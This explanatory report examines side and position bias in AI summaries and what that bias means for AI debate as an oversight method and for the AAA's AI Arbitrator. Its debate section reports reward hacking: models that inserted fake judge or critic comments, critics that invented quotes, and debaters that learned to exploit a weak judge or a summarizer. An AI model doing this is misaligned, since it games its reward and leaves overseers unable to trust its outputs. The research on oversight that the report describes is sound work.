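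In a three-round sequential debate, the second speaker can reply to all three of the opponent's arguments, but the first speaker can reply to only two because the final speech goes unanswered. Carro and colleagues consider this an unfair advantage. The advantage was much smaller in the detective debates. The researchers had planned each side's points in advance, and both rebuttals answered the other side's main case, so the second speaker had no extra chance to attack. This difference in format could explain some of the contrast between the human judges in one study and the model judge in the other.

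It can't explain why five set-ups favored the second party in the Irish results, because the advocates there wrote their arguments separately and neither replied to the other. Perhaps the argument placed just before the model's answer has more influence on that answer. That would fit the preference some models show for later text when they summarize, but the study didn't test it, and two set-ups favored the first party in the same format.

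People don't always favor the first speaker. On debate.org, where human voters picked the winners, the side against the motion won 55% to 63% of the debates and often had the last word. The last speaker won 68% of the time. Liu, Liu and He suspect that speaking last gave the opposing side its advantage, though opposing a motion may be easier than defending one. A tester therefore has to check the particular judge with the particular format, rather than assume that people favor the first speaker and models favor the last.

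### When two biases combine

Order can affect a decision twice, because the summarizer may cover one position in its input better, and the decision-maker may then favor one position in the summary. The results from the detective debates give a rough idea of how such effects combine. In Liu and colleagues' model, speaking first multiplied a side's odds of winning by 1.56, and having the altered presentation multiplied them by 1.44. When the first speaker had both advantages, its odds were 1.56 × 1.44 = 2.25, or a 69% chance of winning. When the second speaker had the altered presentation, the two advantages almost canceled out, and the first speaker's odds were 1.56 / 1.44 = 1.08, or a 52% chance.

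The same arithmetic applies to a summarizer and its reader:

Odds for the side placed first = odds on the merits × summarizer's effect × reader's effect

Suppose a dispute is evenly balanced, so the odds on the merits are 1, and the summary keeps the source's order. Suppose also that the summarizer's better coverage of one position multiplies that side's odds of winning by 1.44, and that the reader's preference for one position multiplies the odds of the side placed there by 1.56. These values come from the debates and are used here to show the pattern; nobody has measured them for a summarizer and a reader working together. The table gives the chance that the side placed first wins.

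| | Reader favors the first side | Reader favors the last side |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizer favors the first side | 69% | 48% |
| Summarizer favors the last side | 52% | 31% |

In two of the four cases, the summarizer's bias and the reader's bias nearly cancel out. In the other two, both favor the same side, and the other side loses more than two-thirds of evenly balanced disputes. Neither bias looks that serious alone, since the summarizer's would give the favored side a 59% chance of winning and the reader's would give it 61%.

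The strength of the evidence still affects the outcome. If the side placed second has evidence that should give it a 75% chance of winning, two biases against it reduce that chance to 57%. If its evidence should give it a 95% chance, they reduce it to 89%. The biases matter most in close cases, which are also where a decision-maker is most likely to need help.

Real effects may not multiply this neatly. In the product experiment, for example, reading the summary first added far more to the influence of negative summaries than positive ones. The summarizer may also favor one side of the argument rather than a place in the order. If it covers left-wing arguments better, it will reinforce a left-leaning reader's views whichever side comes first. It may push a right-leaning reader further right if that reader resists the framing, as some people did in the study of defense spending.

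When the summarizer's bias and the deciding model's bias cancel out, a change to either system can upset the balance. In the Irish appeals, Claude Haiku 4.5 favored the second party and Qwen3 8B favored the first, so replacing Haiku with Qwen could make a nearly fair process lopsided even if the summarizer stayed the same. The same could happen if the summarizer started presenting the sides in a different order from its input.

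An ordinary swap test doesn't reveal this risk. If the summary keeps the order of its source, swapping the two cases in the input also swaps them for the reader, so the test measures only the combined effect of the model's order bias and the reader's. To separate the two, a tester needs four versions of each dispute, pairing each source order with each summary order. In the roof dispute, this would show whether the café owner does worse because the model read her statement second or because the judge did.

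## What does side bias mean for AI debate as a method of oversight?

Debate works only if the judge sees the argument that exposes a false answer. A summarizer that drops or weakens that argument can make the wrong side win. If the verdicts serve as training rewards, the debaters may also learn to tailor their arguments to the summarizer. Researchers don't seem to have measured either effect directly. But several experiments have varied how much of a debate the judge reads, and their results suggest that the amount matters less than what is left out.

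### The protocol and its central assumption

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AIs on questions that are too hard for people to answer or even check. Two AIs receive a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge then picks the AI that gave the most true, useful information. Only one AI can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. After training, the AI answers questions without a debate.

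"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two AIs debating where someone should go on vacation. One suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali. The first objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge only has to follow the dispute about the passport, rather than compare everything about the two places.

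The central assumption of debate is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, honesty is the best strategy, because an able opponent would expose any lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as a claim to test, and it may hold for some questions and judges but not others. Debate also requires the judge to see the refutation. A summary might say that Bali is warmer than Alaska but that the passport could arrive too late. This includes both options and the objection to Bali but leaves out the reply to that objection, so the judge chooses Alaska.

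### Who shortens the record

Even in a full debate, the judge reads only a fraction of the possible arguments. If every statement has five plausible replies, there are 15,625 possible sequences for the next six statements, and the judge sees one of them. Irving and colleagues argue that one line of argument can be enough if both debaters make their best move each time. They compare it to a game of Go between two strong players, which gives some evidence of which opening move was better.

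The debaters also choose which parts of a long source to reveal. In a small experiment by Irving and colleagues, the source was a picture of a handwritten digit, and the judge was an image classifier that saw only six of its pixels. When the pixels were random, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest one beat all nine possible lies for 88.9% of the pictures. The liar had to commit to a false digit at the start. When it could change its claim, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time.

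Irving and colleagues say that debate works only if what the debaters reveal can't be a lie. In their experiment with images, a debater could choose misleading pixels but couldn't alter them. Quotes serve the same purpose in debates about texts. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the judge knew a short story only through the quotes that the debaters selected. A summary offers no such guarantee, because a paraphrase can be wrong.

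In theory, a judge needs to read very little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, consider questions that a computer could answer in *s* simple steps. One debater writes down the result of every step, and the other points to a step it considers wrong. The judge reads the pointer, the result of that step and the two results it depends on. The number of bits the judge has to read is at most:

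log₂(*s*) + 3

For a computation with 1,048,576 steps, the judge reads 23 bits from a record of more than a million. This works because the debater who chooses the step loses if it chooses badly. If a third model chose the step instead and picked one without an error, the judge would accept a false answer even though everything the judge had read was accurate. The result also assumes that the debaters never miss an error and that the judge checks the step perfectly, so it shows what is possible in principle.

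In the roof dispute, for example, if the roofer's AI leaves out the surveyor, the café owner's AI can quote her report in its next turn. But if a summarizer leaves her out after the debate has ended, nobody can object unless the debaters can check the summary, as the parties can with the American Arbitration Association's tool.

Debate is also unusually sensitive to a single omission. Irving and colleagues want a debater to lose if one flaw is exposed, even if the debater's other arguments are sound. A summary that omits only the deciding refutation can therefore reverse the verdict, as omitting one strong argument did in the earlier example with likelihood ratios.

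### What judges gain from reading a debate

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that is right about half the time. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters led judges to more correct answers. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also from 2024, extended the comparison to mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant defended a randomly chosen answer. But judges who could see all the material didn't consistently do better with a debate than by answering alone.

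Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) infer in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that some of the early gains came from finding the right passage rather than from better checking. If so, a summary that drops or paraphrases the debaters' quotes could remove much of what made those debates useful.

Judges may also have strong opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. Either two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds (debate), or one copy argued a single side (consultancy). Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with consultancy barely changed, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15 points for people with mainstream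 views, but less than 5 points and not statistically significant for skeptics.

A consultant resembles a summary that leaves out one side entirely. The detailed results imply that accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant defended the truth, and fell from 61% to 37% when it defended a falsehood. The consultant defended the truth about half the time, so the two changes nearly cancel out in the consultancy average, which makes a one-sided account look almost harmless.

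In the same study, models that imitated particular kinds of people reached 78.5% accuracy after a debate, which seemed to make them promising judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) is less encouraging about AI judges. In that study, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known developments in science and technology, each giving three speeches of at most 100 words. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, while consultancy produced no gain.

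The size of that gain is uncertain. Judging from the percentages, the debate group had only about 92 people. They also started below chance (50%), so they had more room to improve than the consultancy group, which started at 51.3%.

The results for model judges were mixed. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that wasn't quite significant, and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%. These judges had read a short debate in full, with equal space for both sides. So if a weak judge does badly after reading a summary, the summary isn't necessarily the cause.

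### Judges who read only the opening

Elasky and colleagues ran the most direct test of how much of a debate a judge needs. A strong model, the proposer, gave a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. Another instance of the same model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Some judges read the whole debate, while others read only the solution and the critic's opening message. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

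The researchers scored the verdicts with macro-F1, which weights performance on correct and incorrect solutions equally, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. Debate beat consultancy by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairs of models and made no measurable difference in the other two. In the three pairs that benefited, the whole gain came from the critic's first message. Removing the rebuttals changed almost nothing, and the judge gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time.

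The critic's opening message helped mostly by stopping judges from approving wrong solutions. Mistaken approvals fell by 7 to 10 points compared with consultancy, while mistaken rejections stayed about the same. A summary that left out the critic's opening would probably bring those mistaken approvals back, which would favor the proposer.

This study shows that a judge can sometimes do without most of a debate, but it doesn't show that a summary would be just as good. The shorter version kept the critic's opening word for word and removed the same part of every debate, whereas a summarizer decides what to cut each time and rewrites the rest. These judges could also see the whole problem and the proposed solution, so they could test an objection themselves. A judge who knows the source only through quotes has much less to check an objection against.

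Not every judge used that chance. Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts for signs that the judge had worked through the problem rather than just repeated what the debaters said. The table shows how often they found such signs.

| Debater and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Critic's opening only | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B and Qwen3.5 35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
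| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss 120B and gpt-oss 20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B and Qwen3 4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The last two pairs gained nothing from debate. Their judges checked much less once a critic was present, and they checked about half as often when they read only the critic's opening as when they read the full debate. The samples were small, with roughly 40 verdicts per format for these pairs. But the pattern is a reason for caution about giving a weak judge a summary, because a judge that treats a critic's message as testimony may well treat a summary the same way.

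A longer debate can also make verdicts worse. In *MADRAG* (2026), a model scored essays after reading an advocate's argument, a skeptic's argument or both. When it read only the skeptic's argument, its scores showed almost no agreement with the reference scores. Agreement was higher when it read one exchange between the two, but a second round sharply reduced it. The paper suggests that longer debates wander and contradict themselves. A good summary might help, provided it kept both sides' arguments.

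Rebuttals may matter more when the debaters are strongly optimized to win. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write many solutions to each problem and selected the ones that a weaker judge found most convincing. On programming problems without a critic, this selection raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the decline, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On formal mathematical proofs, however, adding a rebuttal lowered accuracy. The main experiments covered only 28 problems, so the differences between subjects could easily change with more data.

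The judge's ability matters too. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained debaters on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. A rebuttal from the proposer gave no advantage with the ordinary judge. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before it answered and limited its response to 50 words, the rebuttal kept the judge's verdicts accurate for longer. A summarizer that treats rebuttals as repetition and cuts them could therefore do the most harm to weak judges, who are also the most likely to need a summary.

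### Debaters who resolve their disagreement

A debate can also end early because the debaters agree. Jiang, Chen and colleagues tested a method in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (July 2026) in which two models work together to find the crux, the specific point that explains why their answers differ. At each turn, a model can keep its answer or adopt the other's. The exchange stops when they agree or after five turns. A weaker judge then reads it and answers the question.

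The researchers used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions that exactly one of the two models had initially answered correctly. The table shows the average accuracy of two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B.

| What the judge read | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Two separate arguments | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
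| A debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| A disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |

Jiang and colleagues emphasize the 13-point advantage of resolution over debate. But judges also did better with two independently written arguments than with debate in 8 of the 12 combinations of judge, models and question set. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, independent arguments also beat resolution on average. This fits the finding that rebuttals add little, and suggests that some weak judges would be better off without them.

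Resolution works because the judge accepts the answer the two models agree on. The models nearly always reached agreement, and the judge then adopted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. This is fine when the answer is right, but the models can also settle on a wrong one, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. On the hardest set of questions, the judges were right less than 40% of the time after reading the exchange between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The models must usually have agreed on a wrong answer, even though one of them had started with the right one.

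In a comparison using GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but lost to it by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups. The researchers think stronger judges can learn from the conflict itself. The differences are small and come from one pair of models, so they only weakly support that explanation.

An agreed answer is the closest thing in these experiments to a summary, because it tells the judge how the dispute came out. It differs from a summary in that the debaters reached it themselves, each could refuse to give in, and the judge still read their exchange. The weak judge's readiness to accept the conclusion it is given is the result most likely to apply to summaries too. Such a judge will probably follow a summary that leans toward one side. A stronger judge might be hurt more by a summary that plays down a real conflict, but this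 is a guess.

### Comparing summaries with full debates

No published experiment seems to have given some judges a full debate and others a model's summary of it, although a limited search could have missed one. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run.

The debates should be about questions with known answers, so that judges' verdicts can be compared with the truth and not with the opinion of judges who read everything. One group of judges would read the full debate, a second would read a summary, and a third would read the original text cut to the length of the summary, for example by keeping only the openings. Comparing the second and third groups would separate the effect of the summarizer's choices from the effect of reading less.

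The experiment should include both orders of the sides. A swap test usually isn't possible when debaters reply to each other, but Carro and colleagues had both debaters write each round at the same time, so the two speeches in a round could trade places. The order within the summary should vary separately, because the judge may also favor a position, as people did in the detective debates. The experiment should use summarizers from several developers, because models differ in which position and which political side they favor.

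Above all, the researchers should report accuracy separately for debates in which each side is right. Suppose the results look like this, where side A is always the proposer and side B is always the critic:

| What the judge reads | Accuracy when A is right | Accuracy when B is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full debate | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Summary | 90% | 60% | 75% |

The average suggests that the summary did no harm, but it pushed the judges toward A whether or not A was right. The size of that push is:

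Tilt = ½ × [(A-right accuracy − B-right accuracy) with summary − (A-right accuracy − B-right accuracy) with full debate]

In this example the tilt is ½ × (30 − 0), or 15 percentage points. Detecting a smaller tilt requires many more verdicts. Under ordinary statistical assumptions, a 10-point tilt would require 300 to 400 in each group, and a 5-point tilt would require 1,200 to 1,600. Carro and colleagues had 507 human participants across five conditions, so researchers would probably have to look for small tilts with model judges first.

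The researchers could also mark the most important refutation in each debate beforehand and check whether the summary kept it. If the verdicts shift mainly when the refutation is missing, the problem is omission. If they shift even when the summary includes it, the wording is a more likely cause.

### Debaters that learn to write for the summarizer

In training, a biased verdict also affects later debates, because the judge's vote becomes a reward that makes the winning behavior more likely. The judge votes after the summarizer condenses the debaters' arguments, so the debaters learn to write arguments that succeed with the summarizer and the judge together.

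Suppose a summarizer keeps a debater's best point 60% of the time when the debater qualifies it carefully and 80% of the time when the debater states it flatly. The judge votes for this debater 70% of the time if the summary includes the point and 40% of the time if it doesn't. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, the careful version gets an average reward of 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.58. The flat version gets 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64, whether or not the qualifications were needed. Over thousands of debates, random omissions would mostly average out, but this difference would consistently favor the flat version.

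If one debater gains an advantage by leaving out caveats, its opponent can learn to do the same. Neither side then has an advantage, but the judge knows less than before because both have stopped qualifying their claims.

A summarizer's preference for one side is worse because the opponent can't copy the advantage it gives. In the protocol of Irving and colleagues, debaters choose which answer to defend. If the summarizer favors one answer, the model can get more reward by giving that answer. After training, the model answers without a debate, so its users would get the favored answer without ever seeing a summary. A fixed advantage for speaking first may affect what the model learns much less, because many training methods compare several attempts at the same turn, and every attempt would receive the same bonus.

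This argument is untested, since no known experiment has trained debaters on verdicts from summaries. But Kenton and colleagues show how quickly a model can learn a judge's weaknesses. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The model learned to insert fake comments from the judge or a critic, and less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them.

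Training a critic alongside the proposer kept the judge's verdicts accurate for much longer and raised the proposer's peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. But in early trials the judge favored long text, so the critics learned to write longer and longer attacks and won almost every debate. The researchers stopped this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also left less room to explain subtle errors. They think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

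A summarizer would remove some of these tricks, since it could shorten long attacks and leave out the bold type and capital letters that some debaters learned to use. But with the weakened judge, critics often invented quotes, and a summary could repeat an invented quote without the text that exposes it. Asking debaters to be fair may not help either. Kenton and colleagues told some critics to confirm correct solutions, but the reward favored attacking those solutions, and these critics learned to attack as much as the rest.

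The direction of the summarizer's bias also matters. Elasky and colleagues point out that rewarding a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. A summarizer that tends to leave out the critic's objections would cause more wrong answers to be rewarded, which is the more harmful mistake. Kenton and colleagues could see accuracy falling because the mathematics problems had known answers. Developers would not have known answers to the questions for which debate is most needed, so they would see only the reward going up.

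## What reduces side bias?

Training a model to prefer its own fairer summaries has reduced side bias in tests on product reviews and tweets. Combining opinions by a fixed rule has made weak models more reliable, but the rule can leave out a lone dissenting opinion. Parties who check a summary of their own case could catch much of what these methods miss. The American Arbitration Association uses such a check but doesn't seem to have published how often parties correct the summaries. No remedy deals with omission, order, framing and misrepresentation at once.

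### Summarizing in both orders

One remedy for position bias is to run the summarizer twice, with a different side first each time, and merge the results. In the earlier swap-test example, with ten arguments on each side, the summary covered seven of A's and five of B's when A came first, and six of each when B came first. If the merged summary keeps every argument from both versions, and each side's shorter list contains only arguments that are also in its longer list, it covers seven of A's arguments and six of B's. Neither side benefits from going first any more, but A is still ahead because merging doesn't remove the model's preference for A.

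The method requires a second run and produces a longer text. Cutting the text back to its original length means choosing again what to omit. Merging can also reintroduce position bias, because a model that merges two summaries has to read one of them first. A safer design would have a program combine two lists of points and shuffle them before a model writes the final text. Neither approach would remove slanted wording that appears in both versions.

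### Summarizing each side separately

Another approach is to write a separate summary for each side. *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives* (Deas and McKeown, 2024) tested this on 907 American political issues with 11 models, all old by now. For each issue, a model received about ten opinionated passages from the left and right and had to write one sentence on each side's view. Deas and McKeown ran each model with a left-wing passage first and then with a right-wing one first, and averaged the scores.

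The format ensures that the summary includes both sides, but the models had trouble keeping the two views separate. On AlignScore, which measures how well the source supports a summary, GPT-4o scored 41 out of 100 for the left and 52 for the right. A sentence copied from the passages scored about 97, but this is a harsh comparison because copied text is bound to score well. The gap between left and right may come from the metric, since most models scored higher for the left on two other metrics.

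Political science students rated GPT-4o's summaries above the human-written ones on all five qualities they judged, including stance and reasoning, though GPT-4o's were twice as long. But Deas and McKeown also found that a passage's position, length and use of emotive words affected how much the models drew on it. Separating the two sides in the output therefore doesn't remove position bias if the model still receives them together.

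Separating the input as well should work better. A model that reads only the café owner's statement can't favor the roofer's over it, and it can't attribute his claims to her. The layered method that reduced order bias in summaries of European Parliament debates also starts by summarizing each speech separately.

When a model summarizes each side separately, it can't match arguments with their rebuttals. Its summary of the roofer's case might devote half its words to the ventilation duct, and only a reader who compares the two summaries would notice that the surveyor had found the duct dry. The summaries can also differ in tone, and the reader still has to read one first.

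### Combining opinions by a fixed rule

When there are dozens of sources, separate summaries are impractical and the sources have to be combined. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey et al., 2026) uses a mathematical rule to combine them instead of leaving this to the summarizer. The paper tests this method on 914 movies with an average of 94 short reviews each.

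First, a model reads each review and scores seven aspects of the movie, such as its plot and pacing, from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). The rule then considers every possible set of yes-or-no verdicts on the seven aspects and picks the set with the smallest total distance from the reviews:

Distance = Σ |verdict − reviewer's score|, added up over all reviewers and aspects

If several sets tie, the rule averages them. Finally, a model turns each verdict into a sentence and combines the sentences into a paragraph.

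The same rule could combine three referee reports on a scientific paper:

| | Novelty | Experiments | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reviewer 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reviewer 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

There are eight possible sets of verdicts. The set 1, 1, 0 differs from Reviewer 1 on the writing, matches Reviewer 2, and differs from Reviewer 3 on the experiments, so its distance is 2. The sets 1, 1, 1 and 1, 0, 0 each have a distance of 3, and the rest are further away. The rule therefore picks 1, 1, 0, and the summary describes the paper as novel, with good experiments but bad writing.

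The rule drops Reviewer 3's objection to the experiments, even if that objection was fatal. In this form the rule is a majority vote, although Aghaebe and colleagues present it as a compromise that avoids one. The total distance is a sum over aspects, so the rule can settle each aspect separately, and the verdict with more supporters has the smaller distance. With scores between 0 and 1, the average score decides. Only an exact tie produces a mixed verdict. For example, the experiments would get 0.5 if a fourth reviewer agreed with Reviewer 3.

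In a dispute between two parties, every contested point is a tie. The owner says the seams were faulty and the roofer says they weren't, so the rule returns 0.5. This treats both parties alike, and the order of their statements can't affect the result, but it ignores the evidence that should decide the case, such as the surveyor's findings.

The next table compares the rule with Fusion-of-N, a method in which the model reads all the reviews and combines them itself. GPT-4.1 graded the summaries out of 10 for how many of the important opinions they covered and how clearly they showed disagreement.

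| Summarizer | Coverage, model combines | Coverage, rule combines | Disagreement, model combines | Disagreement, rule combines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.45 | 6.89 | 1.18 | 6.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.84 | 7.21 | 3.25 | 6.79 |
| Qwen3 4B | 7.09 | 7.03 | 6.68 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3 14B | 7.17 | 7.13 | 6.36 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5 | 7.03 | 6.88 | 6.66 | 5.13 |

The rule greatly improved the two Llama models' summaries, made little difference to the Qwen models' and made GPT-5 worse at showing disagreement. Some of the Llama models' gain probably came from a much easier input, seven short sentences instead of 94 reviews, rather than from the rule. In the one example that Aghaebe and colleagues print in full, both Llama models responded to the reviews with computer code instead of a summary.

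The scores for disagreement are also surprisingly high, given that the method removes most of the disagreement. In the printed example, the summaries contrast good acting with a weak plot, but none mentions that critics disagreed about either. The grader may have counted this contrast as disagreement between critics.

Giving the summarizer both the vote counts and the reasons for each opinion would be a simple improvement. The summary could then report that two reviewers praised the experiments and a third thought they were invalid, and give their reasons. The summary would still depend on the first model reading each review correctly, and its wording could favor one side.

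### Training a fairer summarizer

*Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* introduces FairPO, a form of preference tuning. Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of its own outputs to make the better one in each pair more likely.

FairPO creates each pair by removing some of the sources. Suppose a model summarizes 30 tweets for and against a proposal, and the summary covers the supporters better. FairPO removes three supporting tweets at random and has the model write a second summary. It then restores them, removes three opposing tweets and has the model write a third. FairPO scores all three summaries with Equal Coverage, the measure for single summaries, and uses the fairest as the preferred example and the least fair as the rejected one.

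FairPO also tries to correct the model's lean across many summaries. During training, it tracks how strongly recent summaries have overrepresented each group (*O*) and underrepresented it (*U*), and gives each preferred summary a weight:

Weight = 2 / (1 + (*O*/*U*)^(*C*/τ))

Here *C* is how far the summary leans toward the group, and τ controls how strongly the lean affects the weight. Suppose opponents have been underrepresented twice as strongly as they have been overrepresented, so *O*/*U* is 0.5, and τ is 1. A preferred summary that leans toward opponents by 1 gets a weight of 1.33, and one that leans away from them by 1 gets 0.67. The final weight is the average over all groups, and the weighting is reversed for rejected summaries.

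The researchers trained three small models on Amazon reviews grouped by sentiment, tweets grouped by political ideology, and tweets for or against a position. They compared FairPO with several alternatives, including a prompt based on the mix of groups in the sources. The table shows averages over the three datasets, and lower numbers mean fairer summaries.

| Model | Single summaries: original | Prompt | FairPO | Whole collection: original | Prompt | FairPO |
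|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.14 | 4.80 | 4.53 | 1.30 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.12 | 4.68 | 4.04 | 1.57 | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.11 | 4.78 | 4.15 | 1.35 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

FairPO reduced the lean across the whole collection, the better measure of side bias, by 62% to 73%, but it reduced the imbalance in single summaries by only 12% to 21%. The trained models favored the same group much less consistently, yet any one summary could still be lopsided. The improvement therefore helps an organization that reads thousands of summaries more than a café owner who has only one case.

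On the tweets for or against a position, which are the closest to a dispute, the prompt left less overall lean than FairPO in two of the three models. This was better than might be expected, since a request for equal attention had failed in the Parliament study and none of the 15 remedies that Alessa and colleagues tried on summaries reliably preserved sentiment. However, the prompt made the summaries worse. When a model compared Gemma's prompted summaries with the originals on fluency, relevance and factuality, the prompted ones lost more often than they won, by 43 to 51 percentage points. FairPO's summaries were about as good as the originals.

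The researchers used the same automatic measure to choose the training pairs and to test the result, so the models could have learned to score well on it without becoming fairer. A small human evaluation makes this less likely. People compared 30 pairs of summaries of Amazon reviews, each with one summary from FairPO and one from a model with ordinary preference tuning. They judged FairPO's summary fairer in 18 pairs and the other model's fairer in nine. They didn't compare FairPO's summaries with those of the original models.

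FairPO needs access to the model's internals and about 1,000 sets of training documents labeled by side. The tweets and reviews averaged 17 to 40 words, so the results may not apply to long legal briefs. Because the method targets equal coverage, it could train a summarizer to give weak arguments as much room as strong ones. It does not directly address slanted wording.

### Checks by the parties

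The people who made an argument are best placed to notice when a summary leaves it out. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) observes that parties often feel a judge or arbitrator hasn't properly understood their evidence or arguments. The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator lets parties respond before the decision.

The tool handles disputes between two parties that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone. It began with construction cases in November 2025 and has since expanded to commercial ones. Both parties must agree to use it. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the claimant files first, the respondent answers, and the claimant can reply. The AI summarizes each party's claims, exhibits and legal authorities, and the parties can correct mistakes. It then summarizes the whole case, including both positions, the key issues and a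 timeline, and the parties can comment on this summary. A human arbitrator sees the summaries and the comments.

In the roof dispute, this would let the owner point out that the summary had left out her surveyor, or object if it said she had accepted that the duct leaked. But the AI then analyzes the key issues and drafts an award, and the parties see neither the analysis nor the draft. If the AI leaves out the surveyor at that stage, only the arbitrator can notice. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* says the draft cites the record and makes the arbitrator responsible for correcting any errors.

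The association's published accounts of the tool don't seem to report how often parties correct a summary or how often the arbitrator accepts the correction. There may have been little to report at first. According to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), the tool had not led to any awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to opt in. The association advertises decisions that are 20% to 25% faster and cost at least 35% less, but it first published those estimates before the launch. Travers Smith, another law firm, would like to know how often human arbitrators confirm or overturn the AI's decisions.

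Correction counts would also be easily collected evidence about side bias. If claimants had to restore missing arguments twice as often as respondents, the summarizer might be favoring respondents, or claimants might be checking more carefully. An independent reviewer could tell which explanation is right by checking a sample of the summaries against the filings.

One known fault shows why the parties' check matters. The American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* from July 9, 2026 warn that the page of case highlights sometimes wrongly says the claimant filed no position statement. This may be an ordinary software error rather than bias in the model, but it could hide one side's entire case. The association asks parties who see the error to contact it so it can confirm that the arbitrator has all the relevant information. A claimant who doesn't read the page carefully may never report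 the error.

Unequal skill between the parties is therefore a serious limit. The law firm Dechert advises parties to write clear, concise submissions that an AI can read easily and to prepare for the feedback stage. A café owner without a lawyer is less likely to do either. She might also accept a summary that says she "complains" while the roofer "explains," because every fact in it is correct.

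Parties may also object for strategic reasons. The roofer risks nothing by calling an accurate account of the surveyor's report misleading, but the arbitrator then has to spend time on the objection. The rules normally allow only five business days between the feedback deadline and the award.

Even honest corrections can unbalance a summary by making it longer. Suppose a 200-word summary gives each party 100 words and includes all three of the owner's points but only two of the roofer's eight. If he asks for the other six at 15 words each, his share rises to 190 words, or 66% of the text, and she has no missing points to add. One possible rule is to give each party a fixed number of words and let them choose which of their points to include. That would stop the summary from growing, but it would favor the party who chooses better.

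The arbitrator could also trust the AI too much. In *AI Arbitration*, Gorer (2026) warns of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's conclusions even when they are wrong, and fears that arbitrators could become reviewers of AI output instead of independent decision-makers. *The AI Arbitrator*, an article on the American Arbitration Association's website, argues that arbitrators will probably be especially careful because they know the experiment is important. This prediction is untested, and the extra care may fade once the tool becomes routine.

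In an AI debate, the debaters could check the summary at much lower cost and with more equal skill. But training rewards them for winning, so they would learn to make strategic objections too. One way to limit this would be to require each objection to quote, up to a fixed length, the debater's own words that the summary omitted or misstated. The judge could then compare the quote with the summary without reading the full debate.

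### Checks by the reader

A decision-maker can also check a summary directly. Links from each sentence to its source, like those Judge Rodriguez's staff used, make misrepresentations easier to catch. The AI Arbitrator's July update added more detailed citations to its timelines, and the tool has a chatbot that answers questions about the documents. The American Arbitration Association doesn't report how often arbitrators use the citations or the chatbot. A chatbot also does little to help readers find an omission unless they already suspect what is missing.

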